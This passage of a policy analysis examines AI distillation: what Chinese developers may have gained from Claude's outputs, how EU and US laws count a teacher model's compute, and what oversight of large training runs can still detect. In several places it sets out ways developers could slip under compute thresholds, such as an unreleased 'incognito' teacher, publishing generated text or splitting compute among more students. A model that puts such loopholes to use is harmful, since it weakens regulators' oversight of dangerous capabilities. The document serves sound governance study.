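The exchanges are too few to supply the broad knowledge that a model gains in pre-training, but three of the four companies could have filled a large fine-tuning set several times over. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model, and Lambert agrees that the total could meaningfully improve a model during fine-tuning. An equal share for each of the three companies in the February allegations would be 8 to 21 times as large as R1's set, so CNAS overstates the difference when it writes that such a share would exceed the set "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek's actual share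 would be smaller than the set.

Lambert calls DeepSeek's exchanges negligible, but their number alone doesn't establish that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, and the upper figure for DeepSeek is close to that. The stronger reason to expect little effect is that DeepSeek's models could already reason well, so they had less to learn from a few billion more tokens of reasoning.

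The token counts could be far too high. An exchange may be one short step in a longer task, and if responses averaged only 1,000 tokens, the February total would fall to about 16 billion. Developers also discard many responses. But the counts leave out campaigns that Anthropic missed and exchanges with other companies' models.

Lambert also describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for developers short of chips. However, generating the teacher's text takes only modest compute. If the teacher used 100 billion parameters per token (Anthropic does not publish the figure), generating 400 billion tokens would take 8 × 10²² FLOP, about 2 per cent of the estimate for R1's training. The text is valuable mostly because of the compute, data and research that went into the teacher.

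### From lost efficiency to months of delay

Epoch AI thinks having less compute for research is a more lasting disadvantage for followers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, and some new methods show their full benefit only at large scale. Companies with more compute also tend to pay researchers more. Epoch AI thinks this is why OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, though it credits DeepSeek with important methods too. If Epoch AI is right, discovery requires a lot of compute across a company's whole research programme, but not necessarily a large model.

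Other teams can copy a method once they know it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI did not show users o1's full reasoning, so those reasoning models are a partial precedent for followers making progress when the leading model is closed. The precedent is disputed because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining that reasoning anyway.

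From patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, this gives a rough figure for the delay. A follower that loses a saving of factor s, with the same compute as before, has to wait until better methods make up for it:

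delay in months = 12 × log(s) / log(6)

The delay is about seven months for a threefold saving and about eleven for a fivefold saving. Either would be a serious setback in AI development, but not a stall. The delay would be longer if the sixfold figure partly reflects distillation. If methods improved only threefold a year without distillation, losing a threefold saving would mean a delay of a full year.

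The follower could fall further behind if the leaders also concealed their methods or used unreleased models to speed up their own research, which Epoch AI expects to matter more within a few years. But cutting off access could eventually help Chinese developers. Lambert's *The distillation panic*, in Interconnects, cites the investor Kevin Xu's argument that companies that rely on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave a similar warning in 2024, after training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 answers from o1.

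### Students with more than a trillion parameters

Many of the Chinese models in this dispute are very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Anthropic does not disclose Claude's size, so some of these student models may be larger than Claude, their teacher.

Even if Moonshot could not have built Kimi K3 without Claude, that would show only that it needed a stronger source, not whether a small model can discover a capability. The dispute matters for small models mainly because other developers can download these large Chinese models and use them as teachers. If American companies cut off access to their models tomorrow, anyone training a small model would still have very capable open teachers, which would fall behind the frontier only gradually.

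### Telling a stall from a slowdown

According to CNAS, the ideal experiment would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without American outputs. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the models nor the data. If Chinese developers lost access to American models, that could serve as a natural experiment. Their lag behind the frontier would grow by a month every month if they stalled, but would grow for a while and then level off if they only lost efficiency.

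Something close to such a test has already happened. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it could attack computer systems. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that a new open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete attacks at a comparable level. So withholding one model did not keep the ability from others for long. But Zhipu could have learned from other American models in the meantime, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available to customers and which CNAS mentions alongside Mythos for its cyber abilities.

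Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation in October 2026, which could allow a better test. Moonshot's November model trailed the frontier by only about two months, but it came too soon to be informative because the company could have collected its training text earlier. Observers would also have to separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the chip restrictions announced in November, which could slow the same companies. A shortage of chips should hold back all of a model's abilities, while the loss of Claude should mainly affect the coding and tool use that the companies had allegedly copied from it. If Chinese developers began to pay experts on a large scale and their lag levelled off, that would support Millidge's view that people can replace the teacher model.

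## Legal texts: whether the teacher's compute counts

Some laws single out AI models by their training compute, but a student that took little compute to train may have learned from a teacher that took a great deal. In the earlier worked example, training the student took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, generating its training text with the teacher took 8 × 10²³, and training the teacher took 3.6 × 10²⁵. The European Union counts the compute used to generate the text toward its main threshold, but not the compute used to train the teacher. California and New York have a higher threshold and appear to count neither. New York's legislature passed a clause on distilled models in 2025, but lawmakers removed it in March 2026.

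### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is among the most advanced.

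The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission generally regards a model above this threshold as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer of such a model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

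Developers count compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10²³ threshold, they count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. This includes the compute a teacher used to write training text that is not public, even text the developer threw away. If a teacher writes 100 solutions and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But the developer need not include "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation".

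The student in the example therefore has 4.8 × 10²² FLOP toward the lower threshold and 8.5 × 10²³ toward the higher one, and falls below both. It would exceed the lower threshold if the compute used for the writing counted toward it. But the lower threshold is only indicative, and the Commission can treat a model below it as general-purpose if it performs many different tasks well, as a good 8-billion-parameter model might.

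Because discarded text counts, the student's count would rise to about 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the main threshold, if the company kept only one in 13 of the tokens its teacher wrote. Yet the company could bring the count back down to 4.8 × 10²² by publishing everything the teacher wrote, because publicly accessible synthetic data does not count. The Commission excludes such data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. That reason applies to pages found on the web, but a developer can identify text it generated with its own model.

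A student model's compute count is much higher if it starts from another model's parameters than if it trains only on that model's text, because the developer must include the compute that trained those parameters. Microsoft's MAI-Code-1-Flash began as a compressed checkpoint of MAI-Thinking-1, so its count would start at about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Microsoft had instead trained the same small model from scratch on text generated by MAI-Thinking-1, none of that compute would count, even if the result were equally capable.

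MAI-Thinking-1 itself is close to the main threshold, at roughly 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the earlier estimate. The guidelines allow a 30 per cent error, so a developer could report that figure in good faith even if the true total was 1.09 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

Who owns the teacher may also matter. The guidelines treat whatever a developer does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's "lifecycle". According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller variant therefore still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from did. On that reading, a student could take on its teacher's legal status if the same company trained both, but would not if another company trained it on purchased text. But a student with its own pre-training run, like the one in the example,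 looks more like a new model than a later stage of the teacher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A company that modifies another's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is classed as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise.

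Distillation can change a model a great deal with far less compute than that. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, one pass over R1's fine-tuning set took

6 × 32 billion × 6.4 billion tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is one twenty-seventh of the lower fallback figure. DeepSeek turned Alibaba's base model into a strong reasoner, but DeepSeek would not have been responsible for the result under the compute indicator.

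The Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that year, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the compute thresholds. The Commission planned to review the threshold as one of its priorities for 2026 and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Those criteria may matter more for distilled models, since the Commission would use them to designate a capable student that falls below the threshold.

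### New York, California and the 2023 federal order

New York's legislature at first addressed distillation directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from such a model, if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. These costs included only the final training run, priced at average cloud rates.

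To apply this clause, a regulator would have needed to know only that the teacher was a frontier model and what the student's final run cost. It would not have had to add the teacher's compute to the student's. If an H100 chip costs $3 an hour and runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, $5 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a 32-billion-parameter student on about 16 trillion tokens. The student in the example would cost about $80,000, so the clause would have excluded it regardless of its teacher.

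The clause had several gaps. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. That excluded teachers the same size as the student, such as Microsoft's specialist models, and students larger than their teacher, as Kimi K3 may be. It might also have excluded on-policy distillation, because the student generates the text. A model distilled from another distilled model would also have fallen outside the clause, because the teacher itself had to meet the 10²⁶ test. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small company could have distilled a rival's model without taking on any duties.

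New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, repeals the earlier wording and defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

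The new definition does not mention teachers, distillation or synthetic data, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* concludes that distilled models fall outside the law. Lawmakers removed the clause on distillation, so it is hard to argue that they meant to count the teacher's compute, even if the list of what the total "shall include" is not complete. A compressed copy of a frontier model could still be covered, since compressing a model and training it further looks like a material modification.

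California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. New York's amended definition follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so a student should have the same status in both states. Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under New York's text, these developers must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, but only for their frontier models, and a company's revenue does not make its small student a frontier model.

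President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI and its co-writers from Google DeepMind note that the order did not count the compute used to generate synthetic data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

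The table compares three possible totals for the student with each threshold. The last column gives the total that each rule appears to use.

| Rule | Threshold, FLOP | Student's training, 4.8 × 10²² | With the writing, 8.5 × 10²³ | With the teacher's training too, 3.68 × 10²⁵ | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Below | Above | Above | Student's training |
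| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Below | Below | Above | With the writing |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Below | Below | Below | Student's training |
| New York, amended law | 10²⁶ | Below | Below | Below | Student's training |
| New York, 2025 bill | 10²⁶ and a cost test, or distillation from such a model | Below | Below | Below | Student's training |
| US order of 2023, revoked | 10²⁶ | Below | Below | Below | Student's training |

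Counting the teacher's training would change the student's status only in the EU, because this teacher is below the American threshold. If the company trained the teacher on three times as much text, the teacher would reach 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP and qualify as a frontier model under the California and New York laws. Its student would still count as 4.8 × 10²² FLOP and remain outside both.

### Why a teacher's compute is hard to count

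A developer that buys text from another company's model usually does not know how much compute the text took. For phi-4, an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two would change the total by at most 20 per cent, which is within the EU's margin, because most of the compute went into pre-training. For the student in the example, most of the compute went into generating the text, so the same error could nearly double or halve the total. If the law also counted the teacher's own training, the buyer would have to estimate a figure that the seller may keep secret.

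A developer that obtained text in breach of a rival's terms has a further reason not to report it. In the dispute over Claude, though, a full report would make little difference. By the earlier estimate, writing all the text in the February allegations would have taken 8 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the EU's main threshold.

A developer often cannot tell that a model wrote a piece of text on the web, let alone which model or how many drafts came first. DeepSeek, for example, could not have worked out the compute behind each OpenAI answer in its web data. The EU's exemption is therefore sensible for such text, but it means that two student models trained on identical text can have different compute totals, because one developer found the text and the other generated it with a model.

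One teacher can also have many students. If a regulator adds the teacher's full training compute to each student's total, it counts the same training run many times. If it instead divides that compute among the students, each student's status depends on how many there are. In the example, three students sharing the same text would each have about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the EU's main threshold. With a fourth, each would have 9.2 × 10²⁴ and fall below it, so a company could escape the threshold by training one more small model without changing the others.

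The totals become even less informative when a student model is used to train another student. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter student generates a trillion tokens to train a model with 1 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 1.6 × 10²² FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10²¹, so the EU's main count is 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. If all upstream compute counted, the total would be about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 1,700 times as much.

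Some models contribute to each other's training. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and the finished V3 learned partly from R1. Adding R1's full training compute to V3's would count the compute for their shared base model twice.

### Proposals to count the teacher

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that a developer should count everything that goes into developing a model, including training a teacher model and abandoned versions of the model. They expect that companies would otherwise move compute into whatever activities the rules exempt. They point out that DeepSeek's reported cost for V3, less than $6 million, did not include training R1.

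Their main exemption is for resources that other developers have released openly and for free. The compute behind these is often impossible to trace, and anyone can already use them. A company could abuse this exemption by releasing a partly developed model and then building on it, so Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. This rule would also stop a company from lowering its EU total by publishing its teacher's text just before training on it.

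For closed models, the proposal would let developers estimate the compute from market prices and what they know about the model. Developers would list each item in a report that auditors could check. The proposal would also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, so that the rules do not discourage such work.

Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules. A developer that buys a teacher's text may not know the compute behind it, but it knows what it paid. At GPT-4o's 2024 price, a trillion tokens would cost $10 million. A cost threshold would also count solutions written by human teachers, which are expensive but take no compute. At $1,000 each, 10,000 expert solutions would also cost $10 million.

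Under these principles, the student's total would depend on where its teacher came from. If the company had trained the teacher itself, the total would be 3.68 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it had downloaded the teacher from another developer, only the writing and the student's training would count, for a total of 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The student would be equally capable either way, so the total would be a better measure of the developer's effort than of the model's abilities. Casper and colleagues do not say how to divide a shared teacher's compute, but they suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models instead of individual models. Regulators could then count a company's teacher and students once, as a group.

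The main objection to counting all upstream compute is that the threshold would then cover small models that pose little danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes sparing small companies, academics and individual researchers as one of the purposes of a threshold. The 1-billion-parameter model above would need less training than many academic models, yet a full count would put it above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A full count would also put many research models that learn from text by small rewriters above the threshold, since developers often train the rewriters by distillation too. Nor would the count reflect how much the student learned. It would add the same 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a student that trained on the teacher's text for an hour as for one that trained on it for a month.

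This is a strong objection to adding the teacher's compute to every student's total, but it doesn't rule out taking the teacher into account in another way. New York's 2025 bill did so but covered only students above a minimum cost, which would have protected nearly all small developers. However, a student that costs less than the minimum can still be very capable. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, one pass over R1's solutions would cost about $2,000 at the chip price assumed above.

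Even a complete count of training compute would weigh very different uses of it equally. According to Epoch AI and its co-writers, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Since then, reinforcement learning has produced large gains from much less compute. Epoch AI and its co-writers estimate that training OpenAI's o1 to reason took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. That training, combined with longer reasoning, raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 48 to 77 per cent.

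They also criticise rules for leaving out reward models, which grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The EU's guidelines exempt the compute used to train a reward model, but not the compute used to run it. The total for the 4-billion-parameter olympiad model would therefore exclude the compute used to train the models that helped to grade its attempts.

Compute spent after training isn't counted either, so the long attempts that brought the olympiad model close to its teacher's scores add nothing to its training compute.

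## Policy analysis: what oversight of large training runs can still reach

If models must be large to discover a capability but not to run it, dangerous capabilities may appear first in the largest training runs, which would give regulators who watch those runs a warning before the capabilities spread. But compute thresholds would not catch the spread itself, because once a large model has a capability, a small student model can learn it in a training run far below any threshold.

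### Why the largest runs give a warning

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the first argument as a simple model. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. This efficiency rises because chips do more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

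Rising efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that the same spending buys, so every developer improves, including the leaders (the performance effect).

Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. Pilz and colleagues imagine large investors trying to advance the frontier, companies with smaller budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money, each spending a constant amount. The large investors always have the best models, so they reach the level first. The smaller companies reach it when efficiency has risen enough, and the individuals and academics later still. By then the large investors have reached the next capability through the performance effect, so they keep their lead even though each of their discoveries spreads.

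Pilz and colleagues define the "critical period" as the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz argue that leading developers should use this period to warn governments, which could then prepare defences.

For a threshold in FLOP, only the improvement in algorithms matters. Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10²⁵ operations, but they don't change how many operations a capability takes. If that number falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall from C₁ to C₂ is

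years of warning = log(C₁ / C₂) / log(g)

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that g is 3. A capability first seen at 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 2.1 years to fall below 10²⁵. With Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold fall each year, the warning is much shorter:

| A capability first seen at 10²⁶ FLOP falls to | Threefold fall a year | Sixfold fall a year |
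|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10²³ | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10²² | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

This warning is unreliable even without distillation. Developers may overlook a dangerous capability until outsiders have the model, and some capabilities may never need a large run. DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) accordingly describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for risky models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats them as only a first measure, because better data can make a model more capable without more compute.

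### How a teacher shortens the warning

Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that developers have only the capabilities of the models they train themselves. They acknowledge that leading developers can also give others access, and describe access through a product as reversible. Distillation makes it less reversible, because a student model keeps what it learned from the teacher's outputs after the access ends.

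The 8-billion-parameter student from the earlier worked example shows how quickly this can happen. On 1,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the teacher would generate a trillion tokens in about 19 days, and the student would train on them in about 27 hours. Chips usually generate text at less than half their peak speed, but a company could use more chips or far less text. R1's fine-tuning set was less than 1 per cent as long. Within weeks of gaining access to the teacher, the company could therefore produce a student using less than a tenth of the compute in the EU's main threshold.

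Such a student would not match its teacher at everything, least of all at recalling facts. For students of comparable ability, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and similar methods save up to about tenfold in compute. Their evidence is mixed, since one comparison they cite shows a saving of only 60 per cent and several others measure the student's size, not its compute. Epoch AI's guess was several-fold but probably not tenfold. If a teacher reduces the compute needed by a factor of s, the warning becomes

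years of warning = log(C₁ / (s × C₂)) / log(g)

If the compute required falls threefold each year, a threefold saving shortens the 2.1 years to 1.1 years, and a fivefold saving shortens them to about eight months. A tenfold saving eliminates the delay, so training for the capability can take less than 10²⁵ FLOP as soon as someone can use the teacher.

A developer must train the teacher before anyone can distil it, so regulators who monitor large training runs can learn of the teacher before its capabilities spread to smaller models. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the length of this warning depends on how fast algorithms improve, but with distillation it depends mostly on how long the developer waits before giving others access to the teacher. A regulator that first examines a model on the day of its release may have only weeks to act.

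### Compute spent on running models

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) describes how compute spent on running a model can substitute for training compute. One way is to let the model work longer on each answer. As an illustration, Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more compute per answer, although current methods often stop helping before that point.

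A developer can also turn the longer work into training data. The developer has the model produce answers using a lot of computation, trains a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. It started as a network with random parameters, which suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program ran the network thousands of times before each move, which made it play better than the network alone. The network then learned to predict the moves that the search had chosen, which made the next round of searching stronger. Within three days the system won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was rated 5,185 with the search. The network alone was rated 3,055, which is a professional level.

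The teacher in each cycle had no more parameters than its student and did better because it spent compute on searching. If the method worked as well for language models, a developer could discover capabilities without training a larger model. In October 2025, Ord was unsure that it would, because progress might soon level off and no company had visibly succeeded. Microsoft AI's self-distillation has since used a related cycle, with reinforcement learning in place of the search. A threshold can cover such a cycle only if it counts the compute used to generate the training text, which the EU's main threshold does and the American ones appear not to.

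A company can also run these cycles in-house. According to Ord, the EU's threshold leads to oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could exploit this by training an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling a student below the threshold. A company with no wish to avoid the law might do the same because the teacher is too expensive to serve to customers. Either way, governments would know less about the best existing models, and Ord expects a more abrupt shock when a company finally releases one.

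### Duties on companies and tests of models

Governments could respond to hidden teacher models by regulating companies instead of individual models. Any company above a certain size would report on its most capable systems, including those it uses only internally. Ord thinks the loss of transparency may strengthen the case for this approach. He would also have companies disclose their near-term plans for improving their models.

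Company-level duties would reach most discoveries but do little to limit their spread, because a small company can distil a large company's model. At the prices used earlier, buying the text and training the student in the example would together cost about $10 million, too little to mark the buyer as a leading developer.

Regulators could instead test what a model can do, whatever its training compute. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But his proposal, as *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarises it, applied to models above a compute threshold, so it would miss a distilled student below that threshold. Ord notes that existing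 law would allow the EU, but not California, to rely more on capability tests.

However, nobody can test every model. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Hugging Face already listed more than a million at the end of 2024. A quick test can also miss much of what a model can do, since some models, like the small olympiad model, do much better when they can write at length. And a test comes too late to stop anyone from creating the capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits on capability to limits on compute, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

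Oversight of large runs could make testing more manageable. If evaluators find a dangerous ability in a teacher, regulators can test smaller models for it, starting with the teacher's known students and the most widely downloaded models.

### Duties that follow the teacher, and limits on access to it

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that the duties for a teacher above the threshold also apply to its student, even if the teacher was never released. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. Either rule would cover the incognito teacher, provided regulators could find out about it.

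Pistillo and Villalobos also offer a simpler adjustment, allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold when comparing a distilled model with the threshold. The student in the example would still fall below the threshold, because ten times its EU total is 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than 10²⁵.

Rules based on lineage may soon cover almost every model. Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024, and developers now train many models on text from other models. A spelling corrector that learned from a frontier model would fall under the same rules as a student that can attack computer systems. Lawmakers could limit the rules to students that are expensive to train, as New York's 2025 bill did, but dangerous students can be cheap to train. If lawmakers instead limited the rules to students that share the teacher's dangerous abilities, regulators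 would have to test the students anyway.

Restricting access to the teacher affects the length of the warning more directly. Pilz and colleagues recommend that developers give the parameters of advanced models only to responsible researchers, because publishing them is irreversible. Developers can also watch for customers who appear to be collecting training data, but a student may not need much of it. Epoch AI's estimate of 4 billion tokens for distilling R1 would cost $40,000 at GPT-4o's 2024 price, a small expense for a business.

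Restrictions also lose most of their value once someone releases a comparable open-weight model. In November 2026, the best new open-weight model was about two months behind the leading closed models. A company that keeps its teacher model private may give governments a few months to prepare, but it can't prevent the capability from spreading if its competitors publish their own models.

### Internal use and Amodei's waiting period

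On 30 November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline of possible legislation for frontier developers. Several of its provisions would apply before a model's release. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block dangerous training or internal use.

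Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. It would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed a training run.

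The waiting period would slow the kind of cycle Ord describes, since using a new model to teach its successor would presumably count as improving a frontier model. It might not cover training a small student, which need not be a frontier model. The proposal also restricts how a company uses its new model in AI development, so it would not necessarily stop the company from selling access in the meantime. A foreign developer could then start distilling the model while its American owner was still waiting. To protect the warning period, the law would also have to delay release, or at least require evaluators to finish their tests before it.

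Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the idea but considers 60 to 90 days too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group estimates that the rule would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and that the United States therefore needs an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

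Enforcement would depend heavily on the evaluators inside each company. A model that writes training data uses chips in much the same way as one that answers customers, so electricity use or chip counts would do little to distinguish them. Someone with access to the company's records could see whether the text went to customers or into training.

### Much lower compute limits

A low enough compute limit would cover many student models directly, without the need to trace their teachers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify compute limits. These four would ban training starting at thresholds between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, that thousandfold range equals more than six years of progress.

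Scher and colleagues propose the ban with the lowest threshold. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt development towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code and data and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Further training of models that predate the treaty could use at most 10²³ FLOP.

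The draft's articles on definitions, training and research do not mention distillation. They define a training run as computation that optimises a model's parameters, so the student's run does not include the compute used to train the teacher or to generate the teacher's text. But the student in the example takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, so it would need approval anyway. The inspectors could see that its data came from another model, and they would have to refuse approval if distillation were not on the treaty's list of permitted techniques.

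Smaller student models would escape oversight. Training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on R1's solutions took only about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and generating those solutions would have taken about 5 × 10²⁰. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their peak speed could do both in about two and a half days, and the draft lets people keep that many chips outside monitored facilities. R1 and the student's base model are already public.

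This gap matters less for the treaty's purpose, which is to prevent the creation of much stronger models. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using open-weight models that already exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise expects companies could keep serving existing models under such an agreement. If no developer can train a stronger teacher, distillation mainly spreads abilities that some model already has. The draft also bans research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for advanced AI. Scher and colleagues expect that without this ban, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

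The treaty would be very restrictive. It would prohibit much ordinary research, as well as new models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP unless they qualified for an exemption. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded that threshold by mid-2025, and MAI-Thinking-1 took at least seven times that amount. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

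### If small models can discover capabilities unaided

Watching large training runs can give early warning of a capability if the largest investors reach it first. This holds even if the strong version of the claim, that small models need larger teachers, is false. A small model might be able to learn the capability without a teacher but do so only years later, because the performance effect keeps the large investors ahead. The warning fails if a small project reaches the capability first, perhaps through a new algorithm or unusually good data.

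A compute threshold could still cover such a project if its model were small but took a lot of compute to train. That is unlikely at the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless reinforcement learning supplied much of the compute, a model with 8 billion parameters would have to train on about 208 trillion tokens to reach it, six times as many as MAI-Thinking-1 used. The same model would reach the treaty's monitoring level of 10²² FLOP after only 208 billion tokens.

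Rules about lineage and limits on access to teacher models would not help, since there would be no teacher. A waiting period would slow the leading companies but not an independent small developer. Duties on large companies would still cover the small models those companies train, but not small models trained by others. Capability tests would remain useful for any model regulators knew about, but regulators would have no earlier large model from which to learn which abilities to test for.

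Measures outside AI development depend least on how a model learned. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to act on a model's advice about biological weapons. Companies with more advanced models could also help find and repair software flaws before attackers use them. Such defences have limits, because attacking may be much easier than defending in some fields, and protecting people from manipulation by AI might require monitoring their private messages.
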